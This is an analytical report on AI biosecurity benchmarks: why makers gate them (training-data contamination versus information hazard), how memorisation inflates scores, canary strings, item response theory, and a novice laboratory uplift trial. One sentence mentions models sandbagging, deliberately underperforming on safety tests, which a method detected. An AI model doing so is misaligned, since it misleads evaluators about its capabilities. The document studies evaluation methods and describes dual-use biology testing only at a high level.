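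In 2024, FutureHouse released most of the questions in LAB-Bench, its test of everyday research skills, and kept the rest private as a held-out set.

OpenAI built its Bio-Probe test from 21 experimental results it collected from seven academics, who had run the experiments in 2025 or 2026 and had not yet shared the findings publicly. The model receives the background to an experiment and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026) describes the test, and Turner (2026) reproduces the description in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*.

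A model is very unlikely to have trained on findings that no one has published. This protection will end when the academics publish, and until then outsiders cannot rerun the test. The test is also small. If each result counted as one right-or-wrong prediction, a score of 60% would have a margin of error of about 21 points.

In its description of Bio-Probe, OpenAI calls it internal and exploratory but gives no reason for keeping it internal. The academics may want to publish first, a reason unrelated to hazard.

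Gamow Labs, a biology company, explains more directly why it withholds its test tasks. Its *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is unrelated to LAB-Bench, has 20 tasks built from the records of real drug-discovery and genomics experiments. An AI agent sees the records up to a decision and has to choose the next step. The company says that models are unlikely to recall the data from the open internet. The best agent met 40.8% of the grading criteria.

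After its model Astra scored 100% on an existing cybersecurity test, OpenAI built an internal one from newer software flaws, citing "contamination concerns."

### How much memorised questions add to a score

Suppose a model would get 40% on a test unaided but has memorised the answers to 15% of the questions. It gets those 15% right, plus 40% of the other 85%, which is another 34%, so it scores 49%. If $p$ is the model's unaided accuracy and $m$ the share of questions it has memorised, its score is

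$$s = m + (1-m)p = p + m(1-p).$$

The inflation is $m(1-p)$, or 9 points in this case. Weaker models gain more from the same leak. With 15% of the questions memorised, a model that would have scored 20% gains 12 points, while one that would have scored 90% gains only 1.5. Contamination therefore narrows the gaps between models, and it can push a weak model past an expert baseline. The virologists averaged about 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test, so a model with a true score of 20% would score 32% after this leak and appear to beat them.

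The formula assumes that the memorised questions are as hard as the rest. If the model could have answered all of them anyway, the score stays at 40%. If it would have missed all of them, the score rises to 55%.

Contamination can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is, depending on the kind of test. On a knowledge test, it makes the model look more capable, and so more dangerous, and the developer may then add safeguards that the model does not need. On a refusal test such as BioTIER, the error is worse for the public, because a model trained on the dangerous prompts may refuse them while still answering similar requests, and so look safer than it is.

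### A GPQA leak that looked like progress

*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), a report on a new language model, discloses that GPQA questions were in the model's training data. GPQA has no training portion, but on Hugging Face, the data-sharing site, all its questions are under the site's default label, "train". The team's software selected data by label, so it treated the test as training material.

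The model's score on GPQA Diamond rose from 32.3% to 43.4% during training. If memorisation caused the whole rise, the formula gives

$$m = \frac{0.434 - 0.323}{1 - 0.323} \approx 0.16,$$

or about 32 of the 198 questions. The true share is unknown, because the model may also have become better at science. The leaked material consisted of paraphrased questions mixed into a much larger body of text, so the score climbed gradually, with no jump when the contaminated data came in. The rise was also in line with the model's gains on other tests.

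The team removed the GPQA results from its report. It now checks each dataset against a list of approved sections and searches the final training mixture for word sequences that also appear in its tests.

GPQA's protections were poorly suited to this kind of leak. The questions came through a dataset, not a web crawler, so the password was irrelevant. A canary string would help only if the software that paraphrased the questions had also copied the string, which is unlikely.

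### What a private part can reveal

In the worked case, a model scores 49% on the public questions and 40% on the private ones. Solving the formula for $m$ gives (0.49 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.15, the share of the public questions that the model had memorised.

The private part has to be large enough to distinguish a real gap between public and private scores from chance. With 2,000 public and 500 private questions, chance alone could produce a gap of about 5 points, so a 9-point gap would be convincing. With 400 and 100 questions, chance could produce a gap of about 11 points, so it could also explain a 9-point gap. The virology test originally had 322 questions, and the revised version has 279. If SecureBio kept a fifth of either version private, it could reliably detect only gaps of more than about 14 points.

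The two parts also have to be equally hard. *CoEval* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained a small open model to memorise 200 questions from SciQ, a public science test, and then gave it 100 fresh questions on the same skill. It scored 100% on the memorised questions and 74% on the fresh ones, a gap of 26 points. A model without this training scored 62.5% and 53%, a gap of about 10 points, so the researchers attributed the remaining 16 points to memorisation.

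The paper's method probably gives a low estimate. The paper notes that SciQ and similar tests are old and popular enough to be in current models' training data, so the "clean" model may have seen some of the questions too. Memorisation could also explain part of the "clean" model's 10-point advantage on the public set.

Private questions also become less secure with use, because testing a model that runs on a company's servers requires sending the questions to that company. Outsiders cannot compare a model's scores on the public and private parts unless the holder of the private part publishes both.

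### Recent measurements of memorisation

Researchers who have no private questions can test whether a model was trained on the public ones. One method is to hide a wrong option from a multiple-choice question and ask the model to fill it in. Nobody could deduce the option's exact wording from the question, so a match suggests that the original was in the model's training data.

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, used this method and a version that hides a word to test six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, on 513 questions. They found signs of memorisation on 72.5% of the questions. This figure is not the $m$ in the formula, because a model can recognise a question's wording without knowing its answer. DeepSeek-R1, one of the six models, partly reconstructed 76.6% of the items but reproduced none word for word.

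A model may also guess a missing option from a pattern in the others. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) compares newly written questions with existing benchmarks, which helps to separate this kind of guessing from memorisation. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all guessed hidden options much less often on the new questions. The paper suggests that patterns explain some of the correct guesses on those questions. The difference between the rates is better evidence of memorisation than either rate alone.

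*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reports more direct evidence of leaks. In a study of 20 benchmarks, some base models reproduced complete questions and reference answers that were not in their prompts. A base model has not yet had the further training that makes it an assistant, and many research groups start from a public one. A group could therefore truthfully say that it never trained on a test and still publish an inflated score.

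These checks need a benchmark's exact wording, so if the benchmark is gated, only its makers or people they have given access can run them.

### What canary strings do

*Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, an online post, traces canary strings to BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks from 2022. The tasks, and any discussion of them, were supposed to carry one unique string so that developers could drop every document containing it from their training data. Many later benchmarks used a longer string that included the original, so a developer who filtered only for the BIG-bench string would exclude those tests too.

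*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes a second use for the canary string, detecting leaks. A model that can reproduce the string has almost certainly trained on text that contained it. According to the canary-string post, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could reproduce it, as could the later Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Their developers had evidently not removed every document with the string. This doesn't prove that the models trained on test questions, because the string also appears in blog posts about testing.

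The post says that Google filters its training data by searching for the text of benchmark questions instead of canary strings. Its author considers this weaker, since Google may overlook some benchmarks and some discussions of their answers. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that the method is stronger, because it catches questions that people have copied without the string.

Such copies are common enough to matter. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which describes a tool for searching very large collections of web text, reports finding benchmark questions, including some from GPQA, in blogs and papers that had quoted them as examples. Such a short quotation is unlikely to include the string.

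Gating a benchmark also makes it harder to check training data for leaks. A developer can search for the questions only if it has them, so the benchmark's makers would have to hand over the material they want to keep out of training. Developers could instead search for a canary string, which doesn't require having the questions, but this works only if the person who leaks them copies the string too.

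### Different problems, different measures

*BenchMarker* flags a question as contaminated only if the question itself appears online. A page that only explains the underlying fact doesn't count, because a model that learns the fact from it has acquired real knowledge. That page is the main concern for information hazard, because an attacker wants the fact rather than the test question.

The usual restrictions therefore work differently against the two problems:

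| Measure | Effect on contamination | Effect on information hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Password that the makers publish | Stops web crawlers, but not people who repost questions | None, because any reader can open the file |
| Canary string | Helps developers remove or detect copies that carry it | None |
| Vetting of applicants | Limits the number of copies, but some go to companies that train models | Keeps out readers whom the makers do not trust |
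| Private part | Exposes memorisation of the public part | Protects only the private questions |
| New questions to replace leaked ones | Allows clean scores again | None, because the old questions still circulate |

Vetting applicants to limit hazard can favour those who pose the greater risk of contamination. A benchmark's makers might reasonably trust a large AI company with a security team more than an unknown student to handle hazardous questions, but the company is the greater contamination risk because, unlike the student, it can train a leading model. SecureBio has to let developers test their own models, so it relies on a rule that they must not train on the virology test.

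When researchers test a model through a company's interface, they also reveal every question to the company. The company does not receive the answer key, but its staff or a stronger model could work out many of the answers. A contract can forbid the company to keep the questions or train on them, though the researchers can't easily check that it complies. They can avoid the problem if they can download the model and run it on their own computers.

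The two reasons also last for different lengths of time. Contamination is a reason to restrict a test only until its makers retire it. LAB-Bench seems to be approaching that point. Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) report in *LABBench2* that models have come close to the maximum score, or surpassed humans, on several parts of LAB-Bench. They released a successor with more than 1,900 tasks, along with software for running it. Models' accuracy was 26 to 46 points lower on the new test.

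FutureHouse might now be able to publish LAB-Bench's private questions with little downside. However, Laurent and colleagues reworded some of the old literature questions for the new test. If any of those were private, publishing the originals could give away answers to a test still in use.

Hazard is still a reason to restrict a test after it stops being useful for measuring models, because a question that reveals a dangerous technique still reveals it once every model can answer correctly. Publishing the question and its answer can do harm even when chatbots know the answer, since many models refuse such requests and an answer key checked by specialists is more reliable than a chatbot's reply.

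### How makers explain their restrictions

The GPT-6.2 system card describes one restriction that is clearly based on hazard. OpenAI invited two pandemic science experts to try to extract sensitive unpublished information about biological threats from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. OpenAI published their overall verdict, that the model was weak at coming up with new threats, but withheld the specific findings because they could draw attention to harmful ideas. This reason would apply just as strongly if no company ever trained on the findings.

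The same card describes EUREKA-Bench, an internal test of whether a model can invent new methods for prediction problems in computational biology, such as estimating a protein's stability. OpenAI treats it as a proxy for scientific creativity, which it says could open up dangerous lines of research. Nothing in the description suggests that the tasks themselves would help an attacker. A test can measure a worrying ability with harmless questions, so its subject alone does not justify restricting it as a hazard. Contamination might justify keeping the tasks private, but OpenAI does not give that reason either in the passages that Turner reproduced.

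*ABC-Bench* omits the prompt for one of its three tasks and explains in its impact statement that publishing tests of dual-use abilities could create an attention hazard. It adds that the tasks cover abilities already documented in public literature, but its results section describes the task with the missing prompt as having no published protocol. The claim about public literature therefore fits the other two tasks better, and the lack of a published protocol is a good reason to omit the prompt. Omitting it also limits contamination, though the paper does not mention this.

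Quan and colleagues dealt with memorisation separately from hazard in SPIKE-Bench. Their prompts describe the required properties instead of naming a database entry, which would mainly test what a model remembered. They also compared the models' outputs with a large protein database and concluded that the models weren't reproducing known sequences. The review of requests for the prompts is therefore mainly a precaution against hazard.

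SecureBio's restrictions are harder to classify. The virology test covers standard methods in a sensitive field, so hazard and training-data leaks are both plausible reasons for restricting it. For the molecular biology test, leaks and licensing income are likelier reasons than hazard. Preventing leaks explains very little about why access to the WMDP forget corpus is restricted.

### What the confusion costs

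Calling questions hazardous can shield weak ones from scrutiny. People who are not biosecurity specialists are reluctant to challenge the claim, and those who ask for proof may seem careless. Many faults in benchmarks have nothing to do with biology. Because O'Brien and colleagues could examine every question in WMDP-Bio, they found that always choosing the longest option scored 46%. If Li and colleagues had restricted access to the whole set as hazardous, the fault might have gone unnoticed for longer, and developers would have mistaken some of those points for evidence of dangerous knowledge.

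Contamination is a weaker excuse than hazard for avoiding scrutiny. A team that restricts a test only because the questions might leak into training data has little reason to turn away a statistician who wants to look for shortcuts and agrees not to post the questions.

The opposite mistake is to protect hazardous questions only against leaks into training data. A team that does this may consider a published password sufficient. It may also release the questions when models reach the maximum score, or when it learns that developers have already trained on them. Either would be a sensible time to publish a GPQA question, but neither makes a dangerous question safer to publish, and the team can't undo the release.

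Staff changes make this more likely. The people who wrote the questions may remember why they restricted them, but the colleagues who later close the project may know only that the test is old and has a password. Recording the reason for each restriction would prevent some of these mistakes.

The confusion can also weaken protection against leaks. Benchmark makers who think of access only in terms of hazard may check nothing beyond whether an applicant is trustworthy. But a trustworthy company can still contaminate its own model by accident, as the makers of the German and English model did with GPQA.

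### When both reasons apply

Benchmark makers could reply that both reasons often apply to the same question. A question about working with a dangerous virus may help an attacker, and it would also lose its value as a test if a model trained on it. Vetting people who request access partly addresses both problems. A small organisation may reasonably prefer one request form and one set of conditions for everything it makes, because running one system takes less work than running two.

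Marshall and colleagues did not name the topic on which most models failed BioTIER, because explaining a hazard in detail can also be hazardous. Even releasing the harmless questions shows which subjects the makers do not worry about, so a reader could infer a little about what they withheld.

These are good reasons to restrict dangerous questions, but they don't justify restricting the other questions in a mixed set. Reviewers often sort questions by hazard anyway, as they did for BioTIER, so recording the reason for restricting each group would take little extra work. "We restrict these questions because they could leak into training data" is safe to publish. Even "we restrict these because some are hazardous" reveals almost nothing if the hazardous questions aren't identified.

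SecureBio has already published descriptions of BioTIER's themes, including the harmless ones, which also weakens the objection about elimination. Publishing the text of a question about how vaccines work would reveal very little beyond those descriptions.

### Signs that tell the reasons apart

Outsiders often have to rely on the maker's explanation of why a test is locked, but they can check whether it publishes retired questions. A maker worried only about contamination can release old questions when it replaces them, which also lets readers judge the quality of its work. If it never releases any, it may still be reusing them or have some other reason for keeping them private. If the concern is hazard, the maker should keep the dangerous questions locked indefinitely and say so.

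How makers handle harmless subsets also helps show why a benchmark is restricted. If hazard were the only reason, they could publish these subsets at once, so keeping them private implies a concern about contamination or a commercial interest. A maker who wants to avoid leaks can still publish a small sample and exclude it from future scores. SecureBio did something similar with BioTIER by publishing nine sample prompts.

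Makers can usually publish per-question results whether they restrict a benchmark to prevent training-data leaks or because its content is hazardous. A table could give each question an arbitrary number and show which models answered it correctly, without including any of the text. This would put no questions or answers into training data and would reveal little to an attacker, provided that the numbers did not identify the topics. For the virology test, a table that also marked which questions include images would show how GPT-6.2 Astra did on the text-only questions, which its overall score of 61% doesn't reveal. Readers could also spot questions on which every strong model disagreed with the answer key. Neither reason explains well why a maker would refuse to publish even these results.

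Whom a benchmark's maker accepts is also evidence of why it restricts access. A maker worried about leaks should be strictest with companies that train models, while one worried about misuse should be strictest with people whose identity or purpose it can't confirm. Neither concern explains supplying model developers while turning away established university researchers. Licensing income could explain that pattern, as could a shortage of staff to handle requests.

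## Whether benchmark scores track dangerous capability

Li and colleagues compared WMDP-Bio with the 122 questions they had withheld to test whether safer questions track the knowledge that experts had removed. Even a perfect match would not show that scores track dangerous capability, because a score measures how well a model answers questions, while the danger depends on what a person can do with the model's help. Someone who can't recognise a wrong answer, or who has never worked in a laboratory, may get little from a model that scores better than specialists.

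### Tests that models have outgrown

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models all score so high that it no longer separates them. In June 2025, Ho and Berg judged that WMDP and LAB-Bench, two of the three biology tests that developers reported most often, were largely saturated. The third, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), still had room for scores to rise.

WMDP-Bio scores have risen little since 2024. The best of the four open models in the 2026 preparedness report for CWM scored about four points higher than GPT-4 had.

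*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) puts the expert baseline on WMDP-Bio at 60.5%, only about 14 points above the score from always choosing the longest option, which takes no knowledge of biology. The report's composite warning line combines that baseline with a test of predicting whether proteins are toxic and two tests of refusals. Most of the models it examined crossed the line, so the warning does little to help a developer decide which ones need stricter safeguards.

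The gated tests have a mixed record:

| Test | Access to questions | Expert baseline | Earlier score | Scores reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | Public, after hazard filtering | 60.5% | 82.2% (GPT-4) | 78.1% to 86.4% (four open models) |
| Virology Capabilities Test | On request | About 22% | 19% (GPT-4o) | 61% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | By arrangement | 31% | | 48.3% to 61% (13 open models) |

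VCT leaves more room for scores to improve than WMDP-Bio does, probably because of its exact-match scoring rule rather than its restricted access. The pathogen test is also gated, but its scores distinguish poorly between the current open models.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It examines 60 language-model benchmarks and finds nearly half saturated, with higher rates among the older ones. Expert curation affected how well a benchmark resisted saturation, but making its test data public did not. The study covers language tests in general, so biology benchmarks could differ. Still, a maker who wants a test to stay useful should probably spend more effort on hard questions written by specialists than on the form for requesting access.

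### Estimating ability and difficulty together

In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a study for the American research institute RAND, which published it in August, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked what benchmark data can reveal about what AI can do now that it could not do before. Total scores are a poor guide to this because they count a question that every model answers correctly the same as one that only the newest model can answer.

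The team therefore used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It takes a table of which test takers got which questions right, and estimates from it both the ability of each test taker and the properties of each question. In a common version, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(t-b)}},$$

where $t$ is the model's ability, $b$ is the question's difficulty, and $a$ is its power to discriminate, meaning how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. Ability and difficulty are on one scale, so a model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right.

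Suppose $a$ is 1.5 for every question and a new model has an ability of 3, where its predecessor had 2:

| Question | Older model ($t=2$) | Newer model ($t=3$) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy ($b=0$) | 95% | 99% |
| Hard ($b=3$) | 18% | 50% |

On a test with 80 easy questions and 20 hard ones, the total would rise from about 80% to 89%, with more than two thirds of the gain coming from the hard questions. A reader who sees only the total can't tell that the model went from failing most of the hard questions to answering half of them correctly.

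The information one answer gives about a model's ability is $a^2P(1-P)$, which is largest when the question's difficulty matches that ability. For the newer model, the hard question gives about 0.56 and the easy one about 0.024. A tester would need about 23 easy questions to learn as much as from one hard question, so a long test can still measure ability poorly if its questions are too easy.

Multiple choice weakens the signal further, because a model that knows nothing can still guess some answers correctly. Testers can account for this by adding a floor to the formula. With a floor of 25%, the chance of getting the hard question right rises from 39% to about 62%, so the same improvement in ability adds 24 points instead of 32. Always picking the longest option scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, and with that as the floor, the gain shrinks to 17 points.

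The discrimination value also helps to find bad questions. A low value can mean that a question is ambiguous or tests several unrelated skills, according to *Simulating LLM Evaluation Datasets Using Psychometric Models* (2025), an online explanation of the method. A negative value means that stronger models do worse than weaker ones. This can point to a fault in the question rather than in the models, according to an explanation published by AI Engineer (2026), a conference for software developers. SecureBio's virology test has a few questions on which models consistently disagree with the answer key, and a negative value on any of them would be a good reason to ask the experts to look again.

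### What RAND found in the biology tests

Ellison and colleagues found that many of the benchmark tasks are no longer informative. Others form a "discriminating frontier" that still distinguishes between models. Recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that are, in theory, relevant to real-world risk.

This is good evidence that saturated overall scores have understated recent progress. Models ran out of easy WMDP-Bio questions to get right around 2024, and someone who watched only that benchmark might conclude that they had stopped learning dangerous biology. Developers could easily improve model cards by also reporting the score on the questions that still distinguish between models.

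The link between scores and risk is weaker because it depends on a judgement about which tasks matter. Item response theory is a way to score models on whatever ability the questions have in common. If they are all quiz questions, the scale measures skill at quizzes, even if it fits the data well. To learn whether an ability score of 3 is more dangerous than a score of 2, researchers need evidence from outside the test.

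Refusals can also distort the estimates. If evaluators count refusals as wrong answers, a question that cautious models refuse will look harder than it is. It may even get a negative discrimination value if the strongest models refuse most often. In *ABC-Bench*, for example, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every sample of the task with the unpublished prompt, although models in the same generation got perfect scores on the other two tasks.

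The UK AI Security Institute applied the method to safety tests, in which refusing is often the right response. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted it to the results of 192 models on eight benchmarks. Three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly they refuse, how truthful they are, and how they handle harm that depends on context. For several of the benchmarks, about ten questions chosen to suit each model were enough to recover the full score. The method also detected changes to models that run on a company's servers and simple cases of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly.

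A ten-question version would suit gated biology tests, because each run reveals the questions to the company whose model is being tested. But the makers would first have to fit the method to the whole test, which takes per-question results from many models. Only the holders of the questions can produce those results. If they published the results, outsiders could do the fitting without seeing the questions.

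### Epoch AI's case against reading too much into scores

Ho and Berg, writing for Epoch AI, considered VCT substantially more informative than the other two common tests because it targets unwritten practical knowledge. They thought many WMDP questions resembled a science quiz, possibly because Li and colleagues had designed the set for unlearning.

They also doubted one of the LAB-Bench tests, in which models look for errors that the test's makers inserted into published protocols. Invented errors may not resemble real ones, and an attacker could read the correct protocol instead. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, makes a similar point. A model that finds inserted errors may also be able to help with a failed experiment, but finding them isn't direct evidence that it can.

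Ho and Berg asked whether developers' tests as a whole address the objections of the people most sceptical of AI-assisted bioweapons, and found two that the tests hardly cover. One concerns somatic tacit knowledge, the physical skill that people acquire by doing laboratory work and can't easily put into words. The other concerns equipment, since a well-equipped virology laboratory is expensive and hard to assemble unnoticed. They thought the first objection somewhat overstated, because expert virologists don't seem to rank physical skill far above other obstacles. On the second, they noted that quite a lot of people already have access to such laboratories.

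They concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to make bioweapons, and that Anthropic was nevertheless largely justified in adding protections to Claude Opus 4. These judgements are compatible because weak tests leave a wide range of possible risk, and a company that can't rule out high risk may reasonably take precautions. But the same reasoning would justify precautions for almost any strong model, so it doesn't help decide when a developer could safely relax them.

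Ho and Berg thought that progress would probably require laboratory trials with people, but warned that these could mislead too. A trial might overestimate uplift if its tasks were too simple or it supplied equipment an attacker would lack. It might underestimate uplift if it were too short or its participants were less determined than an attacker.

### Novices in a laboratory

The largest such trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), began later the same month. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people in the Boston area with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. About four fifths were undergraduates, and half had backgrounds in biological subjects. The team registered its main outcome before the work began, and its analysis plan before any of its analysts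 knew which group was which.

An independent statistician randomly assigned the participants to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models, then worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

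The five tasks used harmless materials to stand in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus of the kind used in gene therapy, and measure RNA. They received goals but no protocols, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

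The main outcome was success at all three central tasks, namely cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production:

| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.76 |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Cell culture, participants with full attendance | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

Full attendance meant at least 35 of the 39 sessions. AI made no detectable difference on the main outcome, but there were signs of benefit on other measures. The AI group succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked, all except the final step of the DNA assembly.

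Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. They estimated that AI raises success on a typical task of this kind 1.42-fold (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. The best guess is therefore a modest benefit, but AI may provide none.

### How much the null result rules out

The trial was too small for success rates as low as those it recorded. Active Site had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the central tasks. Specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Because about 6% succeeded, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

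Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, explains that few people finished because they had to complete all three tasks. If people had a 40% chance of completing each task, independent of the others, about 6% (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4) would complete all three. At that rate, one or two lucky participants can change the comparison.

Active Site concludes with some confidence that the models did not have a large effect. That is fair if "large" means at least a threefold increase. The 95% interval for the main outcome runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. The data are therefore compatible with a doubling, which would still concern someone worried about rare, catastrophic misuse.

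The trial's conditions bias its result in both directions, as Ho and Berg had predicted. Participants had a working laboratory and, unlike an attacker, did not have to obtain materials or combine the separate tasks into one project. But they could not study outside the sessions, had only eight weeks, and had no strong reason to persist. GPT-5 became available only on day 28 of the sessions, and today's models are much stronger. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

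The trial is more informative about benchmarks than about future risk. The novices had access to models including OpenAI's o3, which had outscored 94% of the virologists on VCT. If a score like that translated directly into practical help, an effect should have been easier to see. The result does not show that VCT is useless, but it does show that a model's beating experts on questions is compatible with little or no gain for novices in the lab.

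Hong and colleagues suggest that users account for part of the difference. Specialists write benchmark questions in technical language and include the relevant details, while a novice may not know which details matter or when an answer is wrong. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although much of VCT depends on images. People who used the models more did not do better at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense for skills that are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

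Computer-based work has produced different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by Scale AI and SecureBio, found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices without them on eight sets of biology tasks, but still did worse than the models alone. The novices therefore did not get the full benefit of the models' ability even when they only had to answer questions, and laboratory work adds obstacles that no question set contains.

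### Bad advice or unskilled hands

Better models would not help novices much if they failed because they lacked manual skill, but the trial's result is already out of date if they failed because the models' answers misled them.

Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a fourth co-author examined this for SecureBio and RAND in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026). They read the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks from the DNA assembly task. Before any bench work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied collection, which a computer can do from the sequences.

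The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly. Many of them had requested the right pieces along with others, then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues looked at each person's last attempt and found that only 33 had used the right pieces. Four of these had chosen an unsuitable method, which left 29 who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did.

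The success rate at the bench is therefore 12 of 29, or 41%, compared with 12 of 56, or 21%, in the earlier count. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that incorrect advice explains part of the low uplift. They also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and that the 2025 models performed much worse with badly written prompts.

The recount is convincing about where people went wrong because it uses their own records of what they did. It can't show how many would have succeeded with good advice. The 29 may have been more careful than the rest, in which case 41% is too high an estimate for the others. Nobody has rerun the trial with 2026 models, so the prediction of greater uplift is reasonable but untested.

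Other evidence from 2026 tempers this conclusion. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether models can design complete DNA assembly experiments. The strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6% overall and passed 27% of its attempts to develop a full protocol. It failed all ten attempts on 14 of the 50 protocol tasks. The failed plans were nearly right but did not pass checks that an experienced biologist makes routinely. Missing basic knowledge was rarely the cause.

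Novices are the least able to spot the error in a nearly correct plan. A specialist might fix it in a minute, so the same model could help someone with training much more. SecureBio reached a similar judgement about GPT-5.5 after three of its scientists spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversations with it. The model tended to give high-level direction and withhold practical detail, which they thought would limit its help to novices but might still help experienced people. Hong and colleagues' trial included only novices, so it can't show how much a model helps a trained biologist.

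### A robot that followed a model's script

In one *ABC-Bench* task, a model writes a script for a liquid-handling robot to join pieces of DNA by a standard method. Software grades the script in simulation. As an unusual check, SecureBio and Active Site also ran scripts from OpenAI's o4-mini on a real robot, with harmless DNA from a commercial kit.

A human assistant loaded the robot, told the model where the materials were, and gave it webcam photographs and the kit maker's instructions. The model worked out the volumes and wrote the script. When a script failed to load, the assistant sent the model the error message and asked for a correction. After that, nobody changed anything. All three experiments worked, and DNA sequencing confirmed the products.

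The model did better with the real robot than in simulation. The team thinks this is because the model did not always check its work thoroughly in simulation, while in the laboratory the assistant kept reporting errors back to it until the script ran. A benchmark score can therefore be too low as well as too high, depending on whether the test includes the feedback a user would normally give.

The robot result contrasts with the novice trial, even though o4-mini was also available to the trial's AI group. In the robot experiment, the kit determined which pieces to use and a machine did the pipetting, whereas the novices had to do both themselves. This suggests that a 2025 model could carry out a well-documented routine when the two hardest parts for a beginner were removed. The experiment does not show that a novice with a robot could do more, because the assistant's experience may have mattered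 and there were only three runs of one routine.

The human baselines in *ABC-Bench* also need careful interpretation. Nine biologists with programming experience averaged 0.20 on the robot task, far below the best models' perfect scores. But some of the experts' errors were in their code, so the models' lead reflects a mixture of biology and programming skill. A trained biologist would not need to write code to do the same assembly by hand.

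### The dispute over hands-on skill

Some commentators took the trial as confirmation that hands-on skill protects the public from novices with chatbots. SecureBio answered that argument in October 2026. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written with four others, argue that the term lumps together abilities that take very different amounts of time to learn:

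| Ability | Time to acquire, by SecureBio's estimate |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as pipetting and sterile work | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Following a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that the expert judgement at the bottom of the table is a barrier. They argue that the skills at the top are not a barrier, since American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year enter an international competition to engineer living systems. These figures show that many people can learn laboratory work, but most of them had teachers, so the figures are weaker evidence about a person working alone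 and in secret.

The trial gives better evidence for part of the claim. More than half of the internet-only group kept cells alive to the required standard without instruction, which Hong and colleagues say was much higher than expected for a skill that people usually learn from a mentor. Five of the 76 people in that group completed all three central tasks without AI help, a low rate that is reassuring only if few people try.

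The more contested premise is that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. It is hard to debate in public because describing the route would create an information hazard. If the premise is true, access to materials becomes a bigger concern and a model's troubleshooting ability a smaller one. If it is false, VCT results deserve close attention because the test was built around undocumented failures. A model's advantage over experts would then matter because a beginner can't learn in a few weeks the judgement that takes years to acquire.

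Whether models can pass that judgement on to novices is a separate question. A laboratory trial could test this by giving novices deliberately failed experiments to rescue, with and without a model. Hong and colleagues' study doesn't isolate this effect, because most of their participants never got far enough to encounter an unusual failure.

### From a score to an estimate of risk

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, states that benchmark performance does not establish that anyone can carry an experiment through from start to finish. Another review, Turner's *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), examines what evaluations measure and how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. It covers benchmarks alongside uplift trials, DNA-order screening and developers' safety policies.

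A simple calculation shows how much is missing. Suppose $N$ people try to cause harm in a year, each with a probability $p_0$ of success without AI and $p_1$ with it. The expected number of additional successes is

$$N(p_1 - p_0).$$

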